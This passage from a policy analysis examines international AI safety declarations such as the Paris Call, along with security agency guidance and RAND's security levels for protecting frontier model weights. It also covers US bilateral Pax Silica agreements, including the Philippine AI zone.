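Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch thinks the leaders have misunderstood the problem. He told cash.ch that society is losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. If he is right, a new UN body is a distraction, and a request to companies depends on the goodwill of the people it should restrain. He proposes enforcing existing law instead, but that works best for governments that can enforce it against frontier developers. Kenya and Moldova have little power over a laboratory in California, and an international standard may be their only means of influence.

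Britain did not sign, although its government shares many of the signatories' worries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", which would include proposals such as Norway's. In LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, the former cabinet minister Darren Jones said that Britain should have joined its "natural allies". He suggested that the government had a motive to stay aligned with Washington because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. That access may have made it harder for Britain to sign a call for all countries to test such models.

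### The Paris Call

France had stayed out of the Call for Control as well. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty political leaders, company chiefs and researchers, in Paris and by video, around his own text. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers had already made promises in Seoul, and both states and companies had backed Macron's 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. But it does seem new for heads of government and frontier developers to sign the same promises about the same models.

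The signatories make three main commitments. They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, accept accountability according to each party's role, and share information and early warnings. The clauses under these headings differ a good deal in strength. In some, the signatories "commit", but in others they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" something, which expresses agreement without committing them to act. The table sorts the main clauses in the copy from the Government of the Netherlands.

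| Who | Verb | What they promise or accept | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to" | A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Whether a framework appears, with no date |
| All signatories | "agree" | Standardized publication of non-sensitive findings, and a public repository | Whether the repository exists, with no date or host |
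| All signatories | "commit" | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize | Compliance, but only where a standard exists |
| Developers | "commit" | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Whether each company publishes them |
| Developers | "commit" | Support for independent evaluation, "where appropriate" | Very little |
| Developers | "commit" | Mechanisms to shut down models within their control | A demonstration, if the company allows one |
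| Developers | "are committed to" | Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | Whether the company describes one |
| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that someone removes or gets around safeguards | Nothing |
| Developers | "recognize" | The importance of monitoring, internal testing and protected reporting lines | Nothing |
| Policymakers | "commit" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether each government opens one |
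| Policymakers | "recognize" | The need for clear liability after large-scale damage | Nothing |
| All signatories | "recognize" | The value of common incident categories, timely sharing, and exploring a cooperation mechanism | Nothing |

Most of the firm commitments apply to developers. The only one governments make alone is on whistleblower channels. It is easy to check and could be among the most useful, because employees often learn of a broken safety promise before anyone else. Governments chose a softer verb for liability, where they would have to change their own laws.

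Some press reports made the text sound stronger than it is. ABC Color wrote that policymakers had committed to clarify liability, and it left out the qualifications on independent evaluation. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* described an incident register that would record a system's instructions and intermediate decisions, like an aircraft's black box, but the signatories agreed to nothing that specific.

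### What developers would have to do

The promise on shutdown is the most concrete. Developers commit to build in a fail-safe way of stopping any model operations "within their control", including training runs and use inside the company. An outside expert could ask to see this mechanism work. Many AI rules start to apply only when a company puts a model on the market, but here developers accept that they might need to stop a model the public has never seen.

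The company could refuse, however, because the signatories gave nobody a right to ask. They also left open who decides that a model must stop, how fast it must stop, and whether anyone should rehearse stopping it. They give "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a developer could perhaps satisfy the clause by limiting what a model may do. Diario Huarpe pointed out that no international authority can order a suspension and that a system spread over many servers is hard to halt. The words "within their control" also exclude any copy that someone else has downloaded. This matters for Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which have released open-weight models.

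Disclosure is easier to check, since a company either publishes an account of its model's abilities and dangers or doesn't. The largest developers already publish such accounts, usually called system cards, with their major releases, so the clause mostly confirms what they do. It might change more at smaller companies. The word "known" weakens the clause, because a developer that never looks for a danger has nothing to disclose.

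Developers promise so little on independent evaluation that it is hard to think of behaviour that would clearly break the promise. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a government institute test its models can carry on as before, and one that allows no outside testing could argue that this is its existing practice.

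The strictest-sounding clause concerns "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognized. It adds no obligation if no authority has set or recognized a standard, or if the law already requires developers to follow one. The clause might matter when an authority recognizes a voluntary standard without making it law, because the companies have now promised to follow it. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all American, and the US government did not sign.

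Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway backed the Call for Control in September but accepted weaker terms in November. "Mandatory" testing became support for testing "where appropriate", and shared incident reports became an interest in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The signatories dropped the proposed international institution and pointed instead to NAAIMES and other existing networks. The most likely explanation is that companies were now signing too, and it is easier to make demands of companies that are not signing. In exchange for giving up stronger demands that no developer had accepted, the governments got several developers to make promises on shutdown and disclosure, neither of which is in the Call for Control.

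### Who signed

The Dutch page lists nine states, three more than the page of the Prime Minister of Canada, where the list is marked as open and still changing. The additional states are Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Japanese government did not sign, so the difference cannot be explained by all three joining overnight.

On 10 November, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, explained the decision not to sign. According to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), he told reporters that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge a particular approach at this stage. El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* also reported that Japan had decided not to sign. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had joined the meeting online and said that she shared its aim but that there could be various ways to reach it,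 including different forms of supervision. She also promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched through the G7 in 2023.

Whoever wrote the Dutch page probably mistook participants for signatories. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, leaders from Britain, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone took part. Together with France, the host, these are the nine states on the Dutch page. The same report, citing the French presidency, lists only six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands.

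It is less clear whether Britain and Sierra Leone signed. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the British government's readout, says the prime minister thanked Macron, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and looked ahead to the G20. It does not mention a signature, which a government that had just signed would normally announce. Sierra Leone has made no known announcement. Either country could have joined later, but the safe count for the launch is six states. Japan therefore signed in San Francisco but not in Paris, and it is doubtful that Britain signed both.

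The Dutch and Canadian lists of companies differ only in that the Dutch one omits Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still included it among ten companies on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch page went up, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the same total. The Dutch list is wrong about Japan, so the omission is more likely a mistake than a sign that Sakana AI withdrew. The Canadian page also names four civil society organizations that the Dutch page leaves out, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organization.

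The Canadian page has the correct list of names but lacks the word "verification", which appears in the Élysée's own text. Canadian officials may therefore have posted a slightly older version.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either. No official EU representative was on the list of participants, and dpa-AFX asked whether France was bypassing the EU on a subject where the EU already has common rules.

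### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA concluded that the text lacks force. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared risk limits. Diario Huarpe noted that it contains no sanctions or binding deadlines, and BetaKit that nobody knows how the commitments will be enforced.

Sanctions were never likely, because governments would need a treaty or national laws to impose them. But the signatories could have set deadlines and risk limits without either. They could have chosen a month for opening the public repository and an organization to run it, without making the declaration any more legally binding. They could also have agreed on an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, at which a developer would hold a model back. The missing risk limit is more serious than the missing deadline, because evaluators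 could build the common framework and produce comparable results but still not know which result should stop a release.

Macron bases his case for the Call on the need to act together. In a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said he had secured "commitments from everyone on three priorities". "Everyone" is an exaggeration, since Japan and the United States took part but did not sign. The signatories jointly make a more careful argument that no state, company or international organization can manage the risks alone because frontier models cross borders, and that developers need clear and predictable rules.

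There is also a practical argument for accepting weak language at first. Researchers want deep access to models to audit them properly, but companies reply, according to Diario Huarpe, that too much openness would expose vulnerabilities and sensitive data. A text that made access compulsory might have attracted no developers. This one gives developers and evaluators a reason to start on common methods, and others can still join.

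CeSIA's description of the text is fair, but it is a reason not to sign only if the Paris Call replaces something stronger. That could happen, because a government that wanted mandatory testing in September can now cite the Call and say it has dealt with the matter. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will be an early test, since the prime minister told the other leaders in Paris that AI would be at the top of the agenda and that he wanted to advance international standards.

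### Stolen weights

Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call mentions the theft of model weights. The closest passage in the Paris Call is about sharing information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which would surely include the theft of a frontier model. Sharing that information would help other companies and governments after a theft but would do little to prevent the first one. National authorities could also include security rules in the standards the signatories have promised to follow.

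This omission weakens some of the promises developers did make. A company can shut down a model only on computers it controls, so a thief's copy would keep running. The developers also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and a thief could try this on a stolen closed model.

The leaders do refer to more explicit documents. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers under the Hiroshima process. It covers physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and gives securing model weights as an example. The Seoul leaders supported putting the code into practice, and the Paris signatories list the Hiroshima process among the earlier efforts they built on. The companies' Seoul commitments also mention protecting unreleased weights.

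Governments have agreed that model weights need guarding, but only by referring to other texts, none of which sets a level of protection. The level matters because measures that would stop a curious employee will not stop a foreign intelligence service. Developers have to look to the security agencies for guidance on which of these threats to prepare for and how.

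## How security agencies turn principles into technical requirements

The British and American cyber security agencies, the NCSC and CISA, released the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development on 26 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. The guidelines were security agencies' first joint attempt at such guidance. The NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security* presented them as building on the summit.

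Agencies have an easier task than leaders in one respect, because they give advice in their own field and don't have to settle export rules. The 18 countries' agencies are of different kinds, as listed in the copy kept by ASD's ACSC (2023), the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency. South Korea's signatory is its National Intelligence Service, while Nigeria's is an information technology development agency. Of the ten governments that signed in San Francisco three years later, all but India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have an agency on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed to the text, so the leading developers have known this advice from the start.

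### The 2023 guidelines

The agencies divided their advice into four stages of a system's life. At the design stage, they want a provider to train its staff, work out who might attack the system and what the consequences would be, and ask whether AI suits the task. If the provider imports someone else's model, it should treat the weights as untrusted code and load them in an isolated environment, since loading a doctored file can let an attacker run commands on the computer.

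During development, the provider should hold its suppliers to its own security standards and track its models, data, prompts and logs. It should be able to restore these to a known good state after an attack. The agencies also want a record of technical debt, meaning the shortcuts that engineers take to finish sooner and have to repair later. They expect AI systems to build up a lot of this debt because developers work so fast.

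At deployment, the provider controls who can access the models and the computers that train them, in research as well as in public use. It computes a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so users can check what they have received. It releases a model only after a security evaluation. Once the system is running, the provider monitors inputs and outputs, installs updates automatically, and lets outside researchers report flaws.

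The guidelines are written in the second person and the present tense, with statements such as "You know where your assets reside" and "You protect the model". They read like a description of a well-run company, and a company that doesn't fit the description has not broken any rule. CISA (2023) also stressed that the guidelines apply to every type of AI system, not just frontier models. A hospital with a small program for reading X-rays therefore gets the same advice as OpenAI, and each has to decide for itself how capable an attacker to prepare for.

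### From guideline to code to standard

The UK government wrote the next version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It arranges the advice under 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, when the owner has to dispose of models and data securely. Like standards bodies, it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so a company has to meet the requirements only if it wants to claim that it follows the code. But such a claim can now be false, which was hardly possible with the guidelines.

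The plan was to turn the code into a global standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and four in five respondents to a public consultation had endorsed it. In its press release, the UK government (2025) promised to update the code afterwards to match ETSI's text.

ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Its 13 principles contain 72 separate items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December 2025 ETSI turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies have to adopt. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave them until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian edition, from EVS (2025), has been valid since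 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition of ETSI's standard (2026) came out six days later. Adoption gives the text official status but does not require companies to follow it.

The rule on protecting model weights is a good test of how much the wording hardened along the way.

| Text | Wording on weights | Who decides how strong the protection is |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, November 2023 | "You protect the model and data from direct and indirect access" | The provider, according to its use case and the threats it expects |
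| UK code, January 2025 | Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights "could be confidential" | The developer, who judges what is proportionate |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | The same as the UK code | The developer, who judges what is proportionate |

The verb became stricter, but the content became, if anything, less detailed. In the guidelines, the agencies explained that an attacker can copy a model directly, by acquiring the weights, or indirectly, by querying it many times and imitating the answers. The British code moved the defence against repeated queries to a separate provision and kept only one sentence about the weights. ETSI changed almost nothing, and even kept a line explaining that one group of stakeholders is included because "the voluntary Code" places expectations on developers, although the document is no longer that code.

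ETSI did add a way to check compliance. Each provision is numbered, and a companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate a system against them. An assessor could fail a developer that had no protection for its model weights, but it is much harder to see how an assessor could fail one that guards against criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service, because nobody has defined what the protection should be proportionate to.

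### Joint guidance on data, machinery and agents

The agencies have continued to publish joint advice on narrower subjects, usually in smaller groups. Three of these documents date from 2025 and 2026.

| Subject | Date | Agencies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to train and run AI | May 2025 | CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI from the United States; the Australian, British and New Zealand cyber security centres |
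| AI in operational technology | December 2025 | The same six, with agencies from Canada, Germany and the Netherlands |
| AI agents | May 2026 | CISA and the NSA; the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres |

The data guidance is mostly about tampering with training data. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. For operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations and waterworks, the agencies are concerned that a wrong AI output could damage machinery or hurt someone. They want operators to keep people in charge and have a safe fallback.

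An AI agent is a system that acts as well as answers, for example by changing files or placing orders. CISA (2026) announced the agent guidance on 1 May, saying that organizations were already using agents in mission-critical settings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organizations to consider what could go wrong and what alternatives they have, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value. The agencies favour starting gradually with lower-risk work, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* adds that the document covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks on it, which partly addresses the leaders' worries about control.

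The agent guidance comes from the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. Their agencies have worked together for decades and can probably agree on a text faster than 18 countries can. But Japan, South Korea, France and the Gulf states are not members. These documents are also written mainly for organizations that use AI, rather than for the handful of companies that hold frontier model weights.

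The same five countries came closest to advising those companies in April 2024, in a joint paper, Deploying AI Systems Securely. They recommended hardening the interfaces used to access the weights, isolating weight storage and using hardware protection where feasible. These measures are far more specific than "proportionate protections", but the agencies did not specify which attackers the measures should stop.

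### What it takes to protect model weights

The most widely used method for turning security principles into technical requirements comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and national security officials, to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is the protection a system needs against a certain class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

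| Level | Attackers the system can probably resist | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, basic training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, sign-off by several people, two independent layers of security |
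| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but a thief who had the weights would only have to pay to run the model. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

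Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. An engineer can memorize a training method but not a terabyte of numbers. Their size is why hardware limits on outgoing data matter at SL4. If a device physically cannot send more than one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes over eleven days, and someone may notice in that time. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect a model while it is running, because the model has to be readable then. Confidential computing addresses this by having the hardware keep the data inside a sealed area that even the computer's own operating system cannot read.

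No single measure protects model weights against all 38 ways of stealing them that RAND identified, which range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the method to research secrets, listing 44 ways to steal them and adding five more security levels. These secrets are harder to protect than weights because someone can pass one on in a short conversation.

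The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a major state's best operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should be able to reach the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most, and about whether limiting the output rate works without ruining legitimate use. A coalition that wanted a common minimum could therefore adopt SL2 now with little technical argument, but specialists would dispute what works in any standard aimed at foreign intelligence services.

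RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Engineers and security specialists have since begun to write a standard for it. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It would put model weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and limit the bandwidth at the edge of each enclave to stop theft even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. That might rule out training one model across several distant sites, which the draft lists as an unsolved problem.

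They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government powers, since it can interview referees but cannot search intelligence files. They thank a security chief at OpenAI and a deputy at Anthropic, among others, though this does not imply endorsement. They aim for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

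### Whether any official text names a level

None of the 2023 guidelines, the UK code, the ETSI standard or the joint guidance on data, machinery and agents mentions RAND's levels or anything equivalent. This is partly deliberate. As RAND explained, general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organization define its own needs, which makes sense when a breach would mostly hurt the organization itself. This flexibility becomes a problem when a breach would also hurt the public, because two companies can follow the same framework and end up with very different ideas of how much security is enough.

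The European Union has come closest to specifying a security level. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That is close to RAND's definition of SL3. However, the code is tied to EU law and comes from the Commission, and no security agency from outside the EU has signed it.

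Developers have been more willing than governments to use RAND's scale. *AI Lab Watch*, a site that tracks company safety plans, noted in *AI companies aren't planning to secure* that Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. The site found no details that would make the plans credible, and DeepMind stresses that they are only recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

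One of the better arguments for a common baseline is that strong security slows research, and a company that accepts the delay alone may lose ground to rivals that don't. If every developer had to meet SL4, that disadvantage would be much smaller. The argument also suits a company that would rather wait to strengthen its security, so it deserves some suspicion.

### The level developers have reached

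No government publishes a rating of any developer's security, so the public evidence consists of estimates and companies' own reports. Thiergart (2025, *Security*), who co-leads the SL5 group, guessed in a May 2025 talk that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though she added that some were well below that. That month, Anthropic reported new protections for its weights against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions.

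A year later the estimate had moved up by about one level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay written in the months after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 and says some had also adopted individual SL4 measures. It cites a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 under the new version of its policy. In that report, Anthropic says it lets only approved programs run and restricts outgoing bandwidth. SL4 requires the bandwidth limit to be enforced in hardware, but Anthropic enforces it in the network, where an intruder who controls the network might lift it.

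The same essay lists several lapses at Anthropic that spring. A misconfigured website system exposed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally published source code for its programming tool. In April, a group of unauthorized users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model itself. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they are still evidence about SL3 because a company at that level is supposed to hold its suppliers to its own standard.

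The best available estimate is therefore that the leading developers are at SL3 or a little above as of spring 2026, though no outside audit has confirmed this. At that level, a state that made a serious effort could probably steal a frontier model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes preventing theft and sabotage of its models as a goal, but the company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

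The levels also become harder to meet as attackers improve, because they are defined by the attackers they must resist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A company that installed updates every few weeks could reasonably have claimed some protection in 2022, but would now be exposed for most of the month. A baseline written as a list of measures would go out of date in the same way, whereas one that required resistance to a class of attacker would become stricter without being rewritten, but would be harder to audit.

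### How a voluntary text gains force

Buyers can make a voluntary text compulsory for their suppliers. The US standards institute NIST wrote SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information, and the Defense Department put them into its contracts. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later calculated the true score as minus 142, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. RAND includes SP 800-171 in SL3, so a developer with the right defence contract already has to do part of what SL3 requires. But the obligation covers only the systems that hold the government's information, and these may not hold the developer's model weights. In December 2025, Congress told the department to prepare security requirements specifically for AI contractors.

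The UK code and the ETSI standard (EN 304 223) include a milder version of this. A company that follows either one and works with an outside provider "should ensure" that the provider follows it too. A bank that adopted the ETSI standard would therefore have a reason to ask OpenAI whether it follows the standard, but the bank would have little power to insist if it badly needed the model.

Certification works by showing buyers which products are more secure. Singapore has labelled smart home devices with one to four stars since 2020, using an earlier ETSI standard, EN 303 645, as part of the test. The label is voluntary for most products, but Wi-Fi routers need at least one star to be sold there. TS 104 216 could support a similar label for AI systems. That label would be of little use for frontier model weights unless it distinguished between levels of security, as Singapore's stars do.

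Insurers can also enforce security advice by refusing to pay when a customer ignores it. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multifactor login for remote access, but Travelers found that it mostly didn't. International Control Services agreed to give up the policy. The threat of losing coverage can help enforce an SL1 measure like multifactor login, but it would probably do less for the higher levels. Most of the harm from a stolen frontier model would fall on people other than the insured developer, and an insurer only prices the losses it would have to cover.

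Legislators already require some protection for model weights, without specifying how much. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the Commission can fine those that do not. The Estonian listing of EN 304 223 includes no EU law that the standard supports, so following the standard does not by itself count as compliance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but they must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes counting any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as such an incident, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

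Smart device security is the closest precedent for the whole route from code to law. Britain published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in October 2018, which ETSI turned into a specification and then into the European standard that Singapore uses. Five and a half years later, in April 2024, a British law made three of the guidelines compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords. At the same pace, parts of Britain's AI code would become law in mid-2030, but the SL5 drafters want developers to be ready for attacks by the most capable states by 2029 at the latest.

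## How bilateral agreements extend a declaration

Two governments that want firmer commitments than a declaration provides can sign a follow-on agreement, a later and usually bilateral text that applies or extends the declaration's principles. This can be faster than legislation, as Britain needed more than five years to turn a voluntary code for smart devices into law. The United States has signed or sought several follow-on agreements with its Pax Silica partners, and the new AI institutes signed their own after Bletchley.

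### Why two governments sign again

Governments usually sign bilateral agreements to get something that the whole group would not accept. In the simplest case, which is money, a government can offer one partner land or loans without owing the same to twenty others, and a factory has to be in one country anyway. Similarly, the United States can license advanced chips for a buyer whose security it has examined, but it is unlikely to promise chips to every signatory of a declaration that other countries can still join.

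Enforcement often depends on the consent of one particular government. For example, a navy normally needs permission from the state where a foreign merchant ship is registered before boarding it on the high seas, and other governments cannot give that permission, however many agree.

Classified information is also easier to share between two countries than among many. The United States and Japan have had an agreement since 2007 on how each protects the other's classified information. If all 25 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration shared such information with one another, each could safely share only what it would trust the least careful signatory to protect. A separate bilateral statement can also bring in a partner whose signature on the declaration would be diplomatically awkward for other signatories, as Taiwan's statement with the United States did.

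The current US administration also has a political reason to prefer bilateral agreements. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government that dislikes global rules but still wants partners will tend to make agreements with one country at a time.

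### The AI Opportunity Partnership

Two documents have the title Joint Statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership, or a similar title. Only India and the United States signed the first, in February 2026, when India joined Pax Silica. Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026) calls it a "bilateral addendum to the Declaration". S. Krishnan, the top official at India's electronics and IT ministry, signed for India, and Jacob Helberg and the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, signed for the United States.

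The second is multilateral. The governments of 35 countries and regions, including Japan, signed it at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25–26 June, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) lists three Gulf states among the signatories, but mistakenly reports that Pax Silica itself had grown to 35 members. Bahrain, for example, signed the statement without joining the coalition. The State Department published the full list of signatories on 26 June, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported.

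The bilateral text came first, and the United States then offered a milder version to everyone. Readers can see the changes by comparing the Indian text, printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement* (2026), with the June text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*.

| United States and India, February 2026 | 35 governments, June 2026 |
|---|---|
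| "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance innovation | "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that do so |
| "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" | "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation" |
| "move beyond the paralysis of fear" | No such phrase |
| "free enterprise" | "fair competition" |
| "our democracies—and our entrepreneurs" | "our entrepreneurs" |
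| Cooperation "under the Pax Silica framework" | No mention of Pax Silica |
| No mention of exports | "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" |

"Pledge", the firmest verb in the bilateral Indian text, does not appear in the text signed by 35 governments. The word "democracies" would have been awkward for Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Leaving out Pax Silica probably made it easier for governments outside the coalition to sign.

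Both versions add provisions on how governments should regulate AI, a subject the founders of Pax Silica barely touched. They also add plans for joint research, cross-border venture capital and investment in data centres, without specifying amounts or dates. For India, the main benefit may have been diplomatic. Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, argues that joining Pax Silica and signing the partnership helped renew the technology relationship after a turbulent 2025.

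Neither version contains a security duty. The signatories want businesses to build "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", but they make no commitment about how secure these should be or against which attackers. If anything, the statement leans against imposing such duties. Helberg presented it as a declaration that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The statement doesn't forbid a signatory from requiring developers to guard their model weights, but companies that object would probably quote Helberg's line.

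### The Philippine economic security zone

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 as its thirteenth signatory, and the follow-on there would be a physical project. On 9 April the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state agency that redevelops former military land, proposed a 4,000-acre (1,620-hectare) site to Helberg. It offered the land rent-free for two years as an "unconditional in-kind contribution", according to the Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica seen breaking ground in LEC by 2028* (2026). An office there would coordinate work on critical minerals, industrial planning, investment and training. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* calls the proposed zone Pax Silica's central offer.

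The two governments soon disagreed about whose law would apply. When Helberg visited in May, the United States was pressing for special legal protections for American investors, potentially including a form of diplomatic immunity, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026). Joshua Bingcang, who runs the BCDA, said, "That's their request but we did not agree to that," according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. The article also noted that such protections would be unprecedented for a commercial site abroad and that the Philippines had spent decades negotiating the closure of American bases.

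Helberg later disputed the reports as taken out of context. In *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance*, Munoz (2026) concludes that Washington did ask for immunity and American jurisdiction, failed to get them, and accepted a zone without either. Munoz also explains that Bingcang wanted to stay within existing law on special economic zones because this avoided a vote in the Philippine Congress.

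There is no security duty yet because there is no agreement, but the physical risks are fairly clear. Munoz puts the zone's expected need at 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, on an island grid whose peak demand is about 13,000 to 14,000 megawatts. China's State Grid Corporation owns 40% of the company that operates the national grid. If Pax Silica aims to keep AI supply chains free of hostile leverage, relying on that grid is a questionable choice. Munoz suggests that the zone generate its own power and that the BCDA include American-vetted cyber security procedures in the utilities it already has authority to build. That would be a security duty in a useful sense, but neither government has adopted his proposal.

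Officials in Manila have given inconsistent accounts of the negotiations:

- On 4 November the presidential palace said that it was waiting for an American response to a draft, and that the governance of the zone was still under negotiation, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines awaits US response on Pax Silica deal, Palace says* (2026).
- About a week later the trade official Ceferino Rodolfo reported "no substantive issues" and expected to sign within the year, in The Philippine Star's *Philippines, US may sign Pax Silica AI hub framework within 2026* (2026).
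- On 20 November President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said there was no deal, nothing signed and "no specific provisions", according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026).

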